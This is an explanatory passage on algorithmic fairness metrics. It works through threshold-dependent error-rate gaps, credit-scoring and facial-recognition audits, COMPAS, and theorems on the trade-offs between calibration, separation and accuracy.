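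A threshold of t is best when a false positive is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. This ratio is about 3.8 at a threshold of 0.79 and about one sixteenth at 0.06. Lenders tend to be near the upper end of this range. The hypothetical lender in the credit-score study broke even at a repayment probability of 0.82, where the TPR gap in the running example is also 0.27. Medical screening is often near the lower end, because an unnecessary test does little harm compared with a missed disease. A lender is therefore more likely to have a large gap between groups in how often it refuses good borrowers, and a screening programme is more likely to have one in how often it leads to unnecessary tests.

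A small gap near the extremes can still be a large relative difference. At a threshold of 0.99, the TPR gap is 0.07, but good borrowers in group A are four times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.79 shrinks the FPR gap from 0.11 to 0.04, but the ratio of group A's FPR to group B's rises from 3.5 to 5.2. If a positive label means detention before trial, fewer harmless people are jailed at the higher threshold, but a larger share of them come from group A.

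The thresholds at which the gaps peak depend on the base rates. If the base rates are 0.2 and 0.05 instead of 0.5 and 0.2, the cuts are 0.78 apart and each gap has a maximum of 0.30. The TPR gap peaks at a threshold of about 0.46 and the FPR gap at about 0.015, so the usual threshold of 0.5 gives nearly the largest possible TPR gap.

### Auditing a range of thresholds

An audit at one threshold is weak evidence of the gaps at another. Suppose a regulator allows an FPR gap of at most 0.05. A lender with a threshold of 0.79 passes. If the lender later lowers its threshold to 0.5 to make more loans, the gap rises to 0.11 and the lender fails, even though the model is the same.

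*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to assess a score separately from any single decision rule. The developers may not know the threshold when they build the model, or it may change over time. Comparing error rates also involves assumptions about how serious the errors are, which the developers may not know. Some settings have no fixed threshold, because a doctor or judge sees the score and makes the decision.

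They propose checking two properties that need no threshold. The score should be about equally well calibrated in each group, and it should separate positives from negatives about equally well. A common measure of separation is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. In the running example, the score is perfectly calibrated and this area is 0.92 within each group. The score would pass both checks, even though one of the error-rate gaps can be as large as 0.27.

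Petersen and colleagues accept this consequence. They construct a similar example, with base rates of two thirds and one third and identical ROC curves, and argue that a risk score should not be required to satisfy separation. Forcing it to do so would make the predicted risks wrong. But a person refused a loan is affected by the decision, not the score, so checking the score can't replace checking the decisions.

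Their example also shows that the same score can over-represent or under-represent a group, depending on the threshold. The same happens in the running example. Group B contains 29% of all positives, but it makes up 19% of the people labelled positive at a threshold of 0.79 and 37% at 0.06. A lender that gradually expands its lending would go from approving too few people in group B to approving too many, by this standard.

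The practical remedy is to report both gaps across the range of thresholds the decision-maker might use. An auditor who has the scores, groups and outcomes for one threshold can calculate the gaps at the others without collecting more data. A lender that records only its yes-or-no decisions can't do this because it doesn't have the scores.

### When the two gaps cancel

A single summary figure can hide the changes in the table. The formula printed in the credit-scoring study by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues is

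½ × |(difference in FPR) + (difference in FNR)|

At a threshold of 0.5 in the running example, group A's FPR is 0.113 higher than group B's, and its FNR is 0.221 lower. Because these differences have opposite signs, they partly cancel when averaged, and the average has an absolute value of only 0.054. Taking the larger of the two absolute differences, or the mean of both, avoids this cancellation.

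| Threshold | TPR gap | FPR gap | Printed formula | Larger gap | Mean of absolute gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.271 | 0.039 | 0.116 | 0.271 | 0.155 |
| 0.50 | 0.221 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.221 | 0.167 |
| 0.35 | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.006 | 0.174 | 0.168 |
| 1/3 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 0.20 | 0.113 | 0.221 | 0.054 | 0.221 | 0.167 |
| 0.06 | 0.037 | 0.271 | 0.117 | 0.271 | 0.154 |

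At a threshold of 0.35, which maximizes pooled balanced accuracy, the formula gives 0.006. An analyst would probably conclude that the classifier satisfies separation, but both gaps are above 0.16. At a threshold of one third, the formula gives exactly zero.

This cancellation is typical of gaps caused by base rates, because the group with the lower base rate has more misses but fewer false alarms. A weaker signal can instead raise both error rates in the same group. When positives in group B have a mean signal of 1 and each group's threshold maximizes its own balanced accuracy, B's FPR and FNR are both 0.15 higher than A's. The printed formula and the other two summaries then all give 0.15. The formula can therefore detect that a classifier works worse for one group, but it can miss a large gap caused by base rates.

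Replacing FNR with TPR in the formula doesn't solve the problem, because the differences then add together in the running example but cancel to zero in the example with the weaker signal.

Gaps of opposite sign can't cancel in the mean of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps, but this mean barely changes between thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50, even though the TPR gap doubles and the FPR gap halves. The larger of the two gaps is 0.221 at both thresholds, but it is the FPR gap at 0.20 and the TPR gap at 0.50. The larger gap also tends to be too high when there are many small groups, because the highest and lowest of many noisy rates are far apart even if the true rates are equal.

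### A credit-scoring study

The choice of summary affects how to read the main result of Pérez-Peralta and colleagues. They tested eight methods for making credit scoring fairer. Two change the training data, three change the training itself, and three adjust the model's output. They also tried all 21 pairs of methods from different stages to see whether two corrections work better than one.

They used 50 simulated datasets of 5,000 applicants and the German credit dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 30% are bad risks. The protected group in the German data was people aged 25 or under. In some tests the researchers combined age and sex into one attribute, for instance by treating anyone who was young or female as protected. They trained each model on one part of the data, chose its threshold on a second part and measured the results on a third.

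On the German data, they found that separation could improve by about a third with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy. This figure comes from the best trade-offs among all the methods and pairs, so a typical method may not match it.

If the researchers used the printed formula, the improvement might not reflect smaller gaps. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.44 reduces the printed measure by a third, from 0.054 to 0.036, and lowers accuracy by only 0.15 points. The TPR gap falls slightly, from 0.221 to 0.203, but the FPR gap rises from 0.113 to 0.132, so the mean of absolute gaps stays at 0.167. If the researchers instead computed the mean of absolute values, as their text describes, the two gaps together did shrink by a third, although one of them could still have grown.

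How they chose thresholds also matters. Their "balanced accuracy" is the mean of the groups' accuracies. When a score is weak and most people repay, the threshold that maximises it may be so low that it approves everybody, which satisfies separation perfectly because TPR and FPR are then 1 in every group.

Some of the results match what a classifier would produce by giving everyone the same label. In the simulated data, 17% of applicants default, so approving everybody gives an accuracy of 0.83 and refusing everybody gives 0.17. One of the best pairs of methods in the simulation has a median accuracy of 0.83 and a separation score of 0.00, the same as approving everybody. The accuracy of one of the output-adjusting methods ranges from 0.17 to 0.83, depending on how the researchers merged the attributes. In the German data, the highest accuracy with age as the only attribute is 0.70, which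 approving everybody would also give. These matches don't prove that the classifiers gave everyone the same label. Ruling that out would require their TPR and FPR, but the published heatmaps show only accuracy and the separation score. Selecting the threshold by the mean of TPR and TNR would have made the problem easier to notice, because a rule that approves everybody scores only 0.50 on that measure.

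On the German data, the pairs with the worst separation scores generally included the equalised-odds correction of Hardt and colleagues, although it was the only one of the eight methods designed specifically to produce separation. This result is also hard to interpret, but small samples may partly explain it. Fewer than 200 of the 1,000 applicants are 25 or younger, and the researchers divided the applicants among three sets, so a group's error rate in the final test may depend on a few dozen people or fewer. Thresholds that equalise error rates in one sample that small can easily fail to equalise them in another.

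The study therefore supports only the conclusion that, on one small dataset, some combinations of methods had better separation scores than others at similar accuracy. It does not establish that a lender can remove a third of the TPR and FPR gaps while losing 2% of accuracy. Its thresholds were not chosen to maximise the mean of TPR and TNR, so it also isn't evidence about thresholds chosen that way.

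### Comparing models that aim for different things

Thresholds can also distort a comparison between a model with a fairness constraint and one without. If the two models are optimized for different measures, part of the difference between them comes from their thresholds rather than the constraint.

This happened in an audit study by Tomar (2025), *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* The study used data from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, to make four yes-or-no predictions about income, employment, public health coverage and moving home. Tomar compared an ordinary model with four methods for making it fairer. One of these, the equalised-odds correction, used held-out data to set a threshold for each group, with the aim of maximising balanced accuracy (the mean of TPR and TNR). The ordinary model and the other three methods aimed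 for accuracy and kept their default thresholds.

| Loss compared with the ordinary model | Whole population | Worst-off group by race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13.3 points | 13.3 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 5.7 points | 3.2 points |

The correction causes a severe drop in plain accuracy for the worst-off group, but the drop in balanced accuracy is less than a quarter as large. Tomar concludes that much of the apparent harm reflects a shift in threshold rather than a real loss to that group. The worst-off group is whichever scores lowest under each model, so it can differ between models.

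Comparing the rules by balanced accuracy isn't fair either, because only the correction was designed to maximise it. The table shows how much this can matter in the running example, where the base rates are 0.2 and 0.05. It compares the best rule without a fairness constraint to the best rule that satisfies separation, for different combinations of aims.

| Aim of the unconstrained rule | Aim of the rule with separation | Measure | Effect of switching to separation |
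|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy | −0.6 points |
| Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy | −1.6 points |
| Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | −8.2 points |
| Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy | +7.3 points |

Separation lowers performance only slightly when both rules are chosen for the same aim, but when their aims differ, it seems to either lower performance greatly or raise it greatly, depending on the measure. Tomar compares rules with different aims. The ordinary model could probably have reached a higher balanced accuracy with a different threshold, so the 5.7-point loss for the population is more likely to understate than overstate how much the correction lowers balanced accuracy.

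The mismatch also affects which methods an auditor would accept. Tomar's main selection rule allows only methods whose accuracy is within one point of the ordinary model's. Of the cases in which the equalised-odds correction narrowed a gap by race or sex, only 1.7% met this condition. A correction optimised for accuracy might have met it more often.

A second test in the study concerns harm to smaller groups. In 94.2% of the cases where the correction narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it also widened a gap between groups defined by both or lowered the accuracy of the worst-off such group. The figure is 74.6% if the test uses balanced accuracy, which is the better measure. Much of this is noise, since two runs of the ordinary model with different random seeds produce the same pattern 55.0% of the time with accuracy and 50.2% with balanced accuracy. The excess over noise is therefore 39 points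 with accuracy and 24 with balanced accuracy.

The remaining loss seems to fall on everyone. Tomar compared each group's balanced accuracy under the ordinary and corrected models, and found that the hardest-hit group's loss exceeded the population's by no more than random variation would explain. Tomar calls this levelling down, and says it happens because the group with the lowest ROC curve limits all the others. A typical test has about a dozen groups, so at least one probably has a low curve.

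A fair comparison would tune every model's threshold for the same objective on the same held-out data. The analyst could then report accuracy, balanced accuracy and both gaps for each model. To measure how much accuracy is lost by enforcing separation, the analyst needs to tune the threshold of the unconstrained model as well as that of the fair one.

### Police facial recognition in the UK

British police changed the match threshold for their face-search software partly because of its effect on different groups, and then changed it back. All UK forces can search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and software made by Cognitec gives each stored photograph a similarity score. The match threshold is the lowest score at which a photograph counts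 as a possible match.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes an independent test of this software for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were in a test database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 searches for people whose photographs weren't. The true positive rate here is the share of the first set of searches that found the right person, and the false positive rate is the share of the second set that returned anyone.

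| Match threshold and measure | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9: searches that found the right person | 91% | 98% | 87% |
| 0.9: searches that returned a false match | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8: searches that returned a false match | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

At the higher threshold, the groups differ in how often the software finds the right person. At the lower one, the statistically significant differences are all in false matches. The false match rate is particularly high for Black women, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The disparity moves from one kind of error to the other, as it does in the running example, but for a different reason. Here, the software gives high similarity scores to pictures of different people more often in some groups than in others. These scores are not probabilities, and base rates play no part in the test.

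Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that significantly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%.

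Some of the matches the police lost in that fall would have been the wrong person, and the reported figures don't show how many. In the laboratory test, a threshold of 0.9 found the right person in 92% of searches, compared with almost 100% without a threshold, a much smaller drop than the police saw. But most of the test pictures were of good quality, whereas pictures from crime scenes are often blurred or badly lit. The laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores, so the loss of correct matches in real investigations may have been greater. The threshold the police briefly adopted may also not have been 0.9.

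The two errors affect different people. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, while a false match can bring suspicion on someone whose photograph is in the database. In its *Summary* (2025) of the test, the Home Office relies on human checks to prevent this. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must compare the faces, and they must look for other evidence before acting. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people the police had questioned after a false match.

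The human checks do not always work. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead and not evidence, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Earlier that month, the Home Office had announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

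The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can be used "at settings with no significant demographic variation". This assurance applies only at particular thresholds. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier test of a different system, NEC's NeoFace, found that two forces could achieve equitable results with a match threshold of 0.6. Finding no statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the error rates are equal, because a small test can miss a real gap. The laboratory's test of the Cognitec software used pictures of 401 people, only 60 of them Black women.

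The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. It was probably lower than 0.9, because the Home Office's summary says that over 99% of searches find the right person at the police's operational setting, compared with 92% at 0.9 in the laboratory's test. Without the exact figure, outsiders can't tell how close the false-match rates measured at 0.8 are to those in actual police searches.

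## What has been proved about the conflict

Researchers have proved two kinds of limits on classifiers when base rates differ, and people often confuse them. Incompatibility theorems show that no classifier can satisfy certain fairness criteria together. Accuracy bounds limit how often a classifier can be right if it satisfies one criterion, such as separation. In the running example, the common cut of 1.31 satisfies separation and lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points. But 89% of positive labels are then correct in group A and 66% in group B, and no rule that keeps the error rates equal can remove this difference.

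### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores with whether defendants later reoffended. As Smola and Smola recount, it found that COMPAS labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. It also found that white defendants who reoffended were more likely to be labelled low-risk than Black defendants who did. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score was calibrated because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended equally often. Later analysts also objected to ProPublica's methods, according to *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016).

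Northpointe's reply did not refute ProPublica's finding. ProPublica took people who had behaved the same way and compared their labels. Northpointe took people with the same score and compared how they had behaved. Both could be right, and in 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that explains why. Let the positive predictive value (PPV) be the share of positive labels that are correct. In any group,

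FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting people. Suppose two groups of 2,000 have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a classifier has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both. In the first group, it correctly labels 700 of the 1,000 positives. Those 700 make up 80% of its positive labels, so it must also mislabel 175 of the 1,000 negatives, an FPR of 0.175. In the second group, it correctly labels 280 of the 400 positives and mislabels 70 of the 1,600 negatives, an FPR of 0.044. A negative in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be mislabelled, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups.

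In the COMPAS data that Zhao and colleagues used, 53% of Black and 40% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR had been equal, the FPR for Black defendants would have been 1.7 times the FPR for white defendants. COMPAS also had a lower FNR for Black defendants, which raises the ratio further. The difference in base rates could therefore account for most of the gap that ProPublica found. The gap can still be harmful, and arrests may not measure reoffending equally well in both groups.

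Separation and equal PPV can both hold when base rates differ between groups only if the classifier has no true positives or no false positives. For example, a bank that lends only to people who are certain to repay has an FPR of 0 and a PPV of 1 in every group. Its TPR could also be equal across groups, even if it turned away most people who would have repaid.

Changing the thresholds only moves the inequality from one measure to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%. At every threshold shared by both groups, the group with the higher base rate has a higher FPR and a lower FNR. Lowering the other group's threshold to 0.30 brings both its error rates to about 27%, the same as in the first group. By the identity, a positive label is then correct about 73% of the time in the first group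 and 54% in the second.

The most accurate rule generally satisfies neither criterion. In the running example, it has unequal error rates, and its PPV is 0.84 in group A and 0.77 in group B. A common probability cutoff therefore does not guarantee equal PPV. PPV is an average over everyone above the cutoff, so it depends on how far above the cutoff their probabilities are, as error rates do.

### Calibrated scores and equal averages

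Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They combine calibration within groups with two further conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions are weaker than separation of the scores because they compare only averages. Even so, all three conditions can hold together only if the features predict every outcome perfectly or the base rates are equal. When the base rates are equal, a designer can satisfy all three by giving everybody the base rate as their score, though such a score is of little use.

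Smola and Smola give a short proof. Let m₁ be the average score of positives and m₀ the average score of negatives. Under the balance conditions, these averages are the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so in each group

p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive must score 1 and every negative 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof uses calibration only to set each group's average score equal to its base rate, so it also works for a miscalibrated score if the average score differs from the base rate by the same amount in both groups.

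The running example has different base rates and an imperfect signal, so a calibrated score has to violate balance. If the score is the true probability r, positives average 0.775 in group A and 0.592 in group B, while negatives average 0.225 and 0.102. Without the balance conditions, the same subtraction gives

(p_A − p_B) × (1 − m₁ + m₀) = p_A × (gap for positives) + (1 − p_A) × (gap for negatives)

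where m₁ and m₀ are now group B's averages. The factor 1 − m₁ + m₀ measures how far group B's scores are from perfect prediction. It is 0.51 here, so the two gaps average 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153. A less informative calibrated score would have a larger factor and therefore a larger average gap. No calibrated score based on this signal can do better than 0.153.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers every way of producing scores, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which condition a designer should give up. They consider calibration crucial for a risk tool, but add that it may still be important to know that the tool violates balance.

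The theorem doesn't prevent a lender with calibrated scores from making decisions with equal error rates. In the running example, the lender can keep r as its score and still use the common cut of 1.31, which satisfies separation. The scores remain calibrated and unbalanced, and the approvals have unequal PPVs.

### Separation and equal selection rates

Separation also conflicts with equal selection rates. A group's selection rate is

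p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Under separation, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their selection rates differ by (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR), where p is a group's base rate. This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the classifier labels actual positives and actual negatives as positive equally often, so its labels carry no information about the outcome.

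Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice with their mortgage example, in which a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers would repay on time. If the bank's preselection has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups, it selects 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. The bank could instead select 30% of each group and keep the TPR at 0.7, but the FPR would then be 0.10 for experienced workers and 0.26 for young ones. Bargh and colleagues therefore urge organisations to check whether base rates differ before demanding equal selection rates.

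The same conflict arises for scores and for the internal representations that neural networks learn. Some designers try to make a representation fair for every later use by giving it the same distribution in each group, both overall and among people with the same outcome. Smola and Smola proved that when base rates differ, such a representation does not help predict the outcome. The adversarial network of Zhao and colleagues avoids this result because it is designed to match the distributions only among people with the same outcome.

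A small violation of both criteria doesn't leave much room for prediction either. In each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection-rate gap + larger error-rate gap) / |p_A − p_B|

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, a lender that keeps all these gaps within 0.05 can have a true positive rate at most 0.33 above its false positive rate. The common cut of 1.31 increases that difference to 0.66, but its selection-rate gap is 0.20.

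Satisfying a compatible set of criteria doesn't prove that a classifier is fair. The "Pokémon theorem" of Smola and Smola concerns criteria that compare averages between groups, such as the average of a feature or the share of people a model selects. If people's features are distributed differently in the two groups, any finite list of such criteria can hold while another fails, even when base rates are equal. The theorem doesn't show that the failing criterion matters for the decision at hand.

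### Keeping calibration and one equal error rate

A designer can avoid the incompatibility by giving up part of a criterion. In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues show that calibration is compatible with only one equal-error constraint at a time, such as equal false negative rates.

For the score in the running example, equal false negative rates correspond to equal average scores for positives in both groups. The true probability r is already the most informative score for group B, so the designer can't raise B's average of 0.592 without breaking calibration and must instead lower A's average from 0.775. One way is to give a random two thirds of group A a score of 0.5, whatever their signal. The score stays calibrated because half of these people are positive. However, the average score of negatives in A rises from 0.225 to 0.408, which is four times the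 average in B instead of about twice. The gap between the groups' averages for negatives more than doubles, and most of group A now gets a score that carries no individual information.

Equalising the average score of negatives instead is impossible here. A calibrated score can give negatives in group B an average of at most 0.20, the group's base rate, but any calibrated score based on this signal gives negatives in group A an average of at least 0.225. A designer willing to equalise only one error rate therefore can't always choose which one.

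### The shape of the accuracy frontier

None of these theorems limits accuracy. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, define a frontier that shows how much a fairness requirement must increase error. For each required level of fairness, the frontier gives the lowest error any rule can achieve minus the lowest error possible without the requirement. This difference depends on the prediction problem rather than on the training method. Their analysis covers equal selection rates and equal opportunity, but not full separation.

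The frontier starts at zero, because a requirement that the most accurate rule already meets doesn't reduce accuracy. It never falls as the requirement gets stricter, and it is convex, which matches what Zeng and colleagues found: each further step reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. To see why, suppose a lender tosses a coin to choose between the best rule for a strict requirement and the best rule for a lenient one. The expected error is the average of the two rules' errors, and the gap between groups is at most the average of their gaps. The best rule for a requirement halfway between the two must do at least as well as this mixture. The argument also works for separation, since the coin toss averages TPR and FPR too.

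Menon and Williamson's formula for the height of the frontier extends the loss of |2r − 1| per overridden label to any threshold c. A rule that doesn't randomize loses |r − c| for each person whose label changes, averaged over everyone. At c = 0.5, this is half the loss of accuracy, because their risk measure gives each error a weight of one half.

Which people's labels must change depends on how closely the features that predict the outcome also predict the group. Menon and Williamson call this alignment. In one of their examples, a feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the outcome is positive whenever x is above 0. Membership of the protected group depends on whether x is above another value, t. If t is 0, the outcome and the group coincide, so a perfect classifier selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other. If t is 0.5, it selects everyone in one group and a third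 of the other, so equal selection rates require fewer changes. Equal opportunity requires no changes when t is 0.5, because a perfect classifier then has a TPR of 1 in both groups.

Computing the frontier requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for real people. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates such a frontier from soft labels, which are estimated probabilities instead of yes-or-no outcomes. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the theory to several sensitive features at once, such as race and sex. The best rule again adjusts the threshold for each person. If the frontier is known, we can tell whether a classifier could become more accurate without becoming less fair, which is possible when it lies above the frontier but not when it lies on it.

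### A limit on accuracy under separation

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive a simpler limit that does cover full separation. Let p be the pooled base rate. For each group, let D be the total variation distance between the features of positives and the features of negatives. This distance is the largest value of TPR − FPR that any rule can reach in the group, so it equals the best possible Youden's J. Under exact separation,

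accuracy ≤ max(p, 1 − p) + min(p, 1 − p) × (the smaller of D_A and D_B)

The proof takes a few lines. Separation gives both groups the same TPR and FPR, so pooled accuracy is

(1 − p) + p·TPR − (1 − p)·FPR

When p is at most one half, replacing the last weight, 1 − p, with the smaller weight p can only raise the total, so accuracy is at most (1 − p) + p × (TPR − FPR). Both groups share this TPR and FPR, so TPR − FPR can't exceed D in either group, and the harder group sets the limit for both. The same argument works when p is above one half, with positives and negatives swapped.

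Allowing error-rate gaps of up to ε raises the limit. Zhong and Tandon compute a limit from each group's D, add ε times the other group's share of the population, and take the lower result. As ε grows, a small group that is hard to predict soon stops determining the overall limit, because the other group makes up nearly the whole population and the small group's own limit therefore rises by almost the full ε.

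In the running example, D is 0.683 in both groups, so the limit is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.683 = 0.889. The best accuracy under separation is 0.852, which is 3.7 points lower. Of that gap, 2.9 points come from weighting false positives by 0.35 instead of 0.65, which overstates accuracy at the common cut of 1.31. The other 0.8 points arise because the limit uses the cut at 1.00, where J is highest, instead of the most accurate cut.

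A loose limit can be true without revealing any loss. The most accurate rule without a fairness requirement reaches 0.865, which is below the limit of 0.889, so the limit alone doesn't show that separation lowers accuracy. The limit is more informative when positives in group B have a mean signal of 1 instead of 2. D in that group is then 0.383 and the limit falls to 0.784, while the unconstrained rule reaches 0.828. Separation must therefore lower accuracy by at least 4.4 points, and the actual loss is 10.5 points.

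Without a fairness requirement, the limit has the same form but uses the distance between positives and negatives in the whole population. Zhong and Tandon estimated the limits on three datasets, comparing white people with everyone else: COMPAS, with records of 7,214 defendants; Law School, which covers 4,862 applicants and whether they passed the bar exam; and Adult, with census records of 45,222 people and their incomes.

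| Dataset | Smaller within-group distance | Pooled distance | Limit under exact separation | Limit with gaps up to 0.05 | Limit without separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.312 | 0.550 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.801 |
| Law School | 0.422 | 0.611 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.814 |
| Adult | 0.551 | 0.650 | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.914 |

On COMPAS, 0.695 with separation and 0.801 without it are both upper limits on accuracy, and the best classifiers may be much further below one limit than the other. The 10.6-point gap is therefore not necessarily the accuracy lost by requiring separation. In the running example, the limit without separation is 0.898, so the two limits differ by 0.9 points, while the actual loss is 1.2 points.

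The COMPAS estimates also contradict each other. The pooled distance can exceed the larger within-group distance (0.336 here) by at most the difference between one group's share of all positives and its share of all negatives. With groups of these sizes, an excess of 0.21 would require base rates at least 23 points apart. Smola and Smola put the gap between Black and white defendants at only 13 points, so at least one of the estimated distances must be wrong.

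Estimating the distance causes another problem. Zhong and Tandon did this by training small neural networks to tell positives from negatives. If a network misses some of the differences, this method tends to underestimate the distance, which makes the limit too low, so a better classifier could exceed it. In their experiments, three existing methods for training fair classifiers stayed below the estimated limits, which is consistent with the theorem but doesn't show that the limits are accurate.

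### A limit on error from selection rates

Smola and Smola give a lower bound on error that doesn't require any distances. For a classifier that satisfies separation,

error rate ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection-rate gap / |p_A − p_B|)

Under separation, the selection-rate gap divided by the base-rate gap equals the absolute difference between TPR and FPR. Substituting this into the formula gives the same inequality that Zhong and Tandon use before they replace TPR − FPR with its largest possible value. An auditor can therefore apply the error bound to an existing classifier, using its selection rates and the base rates, while the accuracy limit concerns classifiers that have not yet been built.

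The common threshold of 1.31 has a selection-rate gap of 0.198, so its error must be at least 0.35 × (1 − 0.198/0.3) = 0.119. The actual error is higher, at 0.148, because the bound again counts false positives at a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.65. The bound is exact if positives are the minority and the classifier has no false positives, or if positives are the majority and it has no false negatives.

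The bound is most useful when a regulator demands separation and also limits the gap in selection rates. If the permitted gap in the running example is 0.05, the error rate must be at least 0.292, compared with 0.35 for refusing everybody. The bound is almost exact here, because a common cut of 2.96 meets both requirements with an error rate of about 0.292, though it approves only 17% of good borrowers. The incompatibility theorem rules out an informative classifier only when the selection rates are exactly equal, so the error bound adds a limit on how accurate a classifier can be when they are nearly equal.

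### When equal opportunity leaves nothing to gain

Equal opportunity is weaker than separation, but it can still prevent a classifier from using the available information to improve accuracy. A constant classifier, which gives everybody the same label, always satisfies equal opportunity. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that for some populations no classifier with equal true positive rates is more accurate than the best constant one, even when randomized classifiers are allowed.

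One of their examples, scaled here to 800 people, has two groups, C and D, and one feature that is either low or high.

| Group and feature | People | Of whom positive |
|---|---|---|
| C, low | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| C, high | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| D, low | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| D, high | 200 | 160 (80%) |

Labelling everyone positive is correct for 520 people, an accuracy of 0.65. The most accurate rule gives a negative label to the 300 people in C with the low feature. It is correct for 550 people, an accuracy of 0.69, but its TPR is 0.36 in C and 1 in D.

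To equalise the TPRs, the decision-maker also has to give negative labels in D. Changing one person's label in C from positive to negative adds 0.1 expected correct decisions, since 55% of these people are negative. Matching the fall in TPR takes about 0.89 such changes among people in D with the low feature, and each one loses 0.5 expected correct decisions. The loss in D is therefore about 0.44, which is more than the gain in C. Because these combined changes always lower accuracy, the best rule with equal TPRs is to label everybody positive.

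The theorem gives a set of conditions that guarantee this result. Overall, more people are positive than negative. Everyone in D has the same probability of being positive, q_D, which is above one half. Some people in C have a probability q_low, below one half, and the rest have one above it. Two further conditions are

q_D + q_low ≥ 1

(positives in C) < (members of D) × q_low

Under the first inequality, each negative label given in D loses at least as much accuracy as is gained by giving one to a low-probability person in C. Under the second, each negative label given to a low-probability person in C requires more than one in D to keep the TPRs equal. The losses therefore always outweigh the gains. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The example with 800 people violates the second inequality, because C has 210 positives and 400 × 0.45 is only 180.

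Pinzón and colleagues also found that a classifier with equal TPRs can beat the constant ones if each group contains some people with r above one half and some with r below it. If refusing everybody is the best constant rule, a lender can improve on it by approving a small random share of the people with r above one half in each group, choosing the shares so that the TPRs match. Each approval is more likely to be right than wrong, so accuracy rises. The condition holds in the running example and probably in most large datasets, but it doesn't guarantee more than a tiny improvement. *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (2024), the journal version of the work, characterises when equal opportunity allows better-than-constant accuracy.

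The simple condition is not enough for full separation. In an invented example, two groups are the same size. In group A, half the people have an r of 0.6 and half have 0.4. In group B, a tenth have an r of 0.8 and the rest have about 0.13, so the base rates are again 0.5 and 0.2. Both groups include people with an r above 0.5 and people with an r below it.

| Requirement | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
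| None | 0.730 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.713 |
| Separation | 0.650 |

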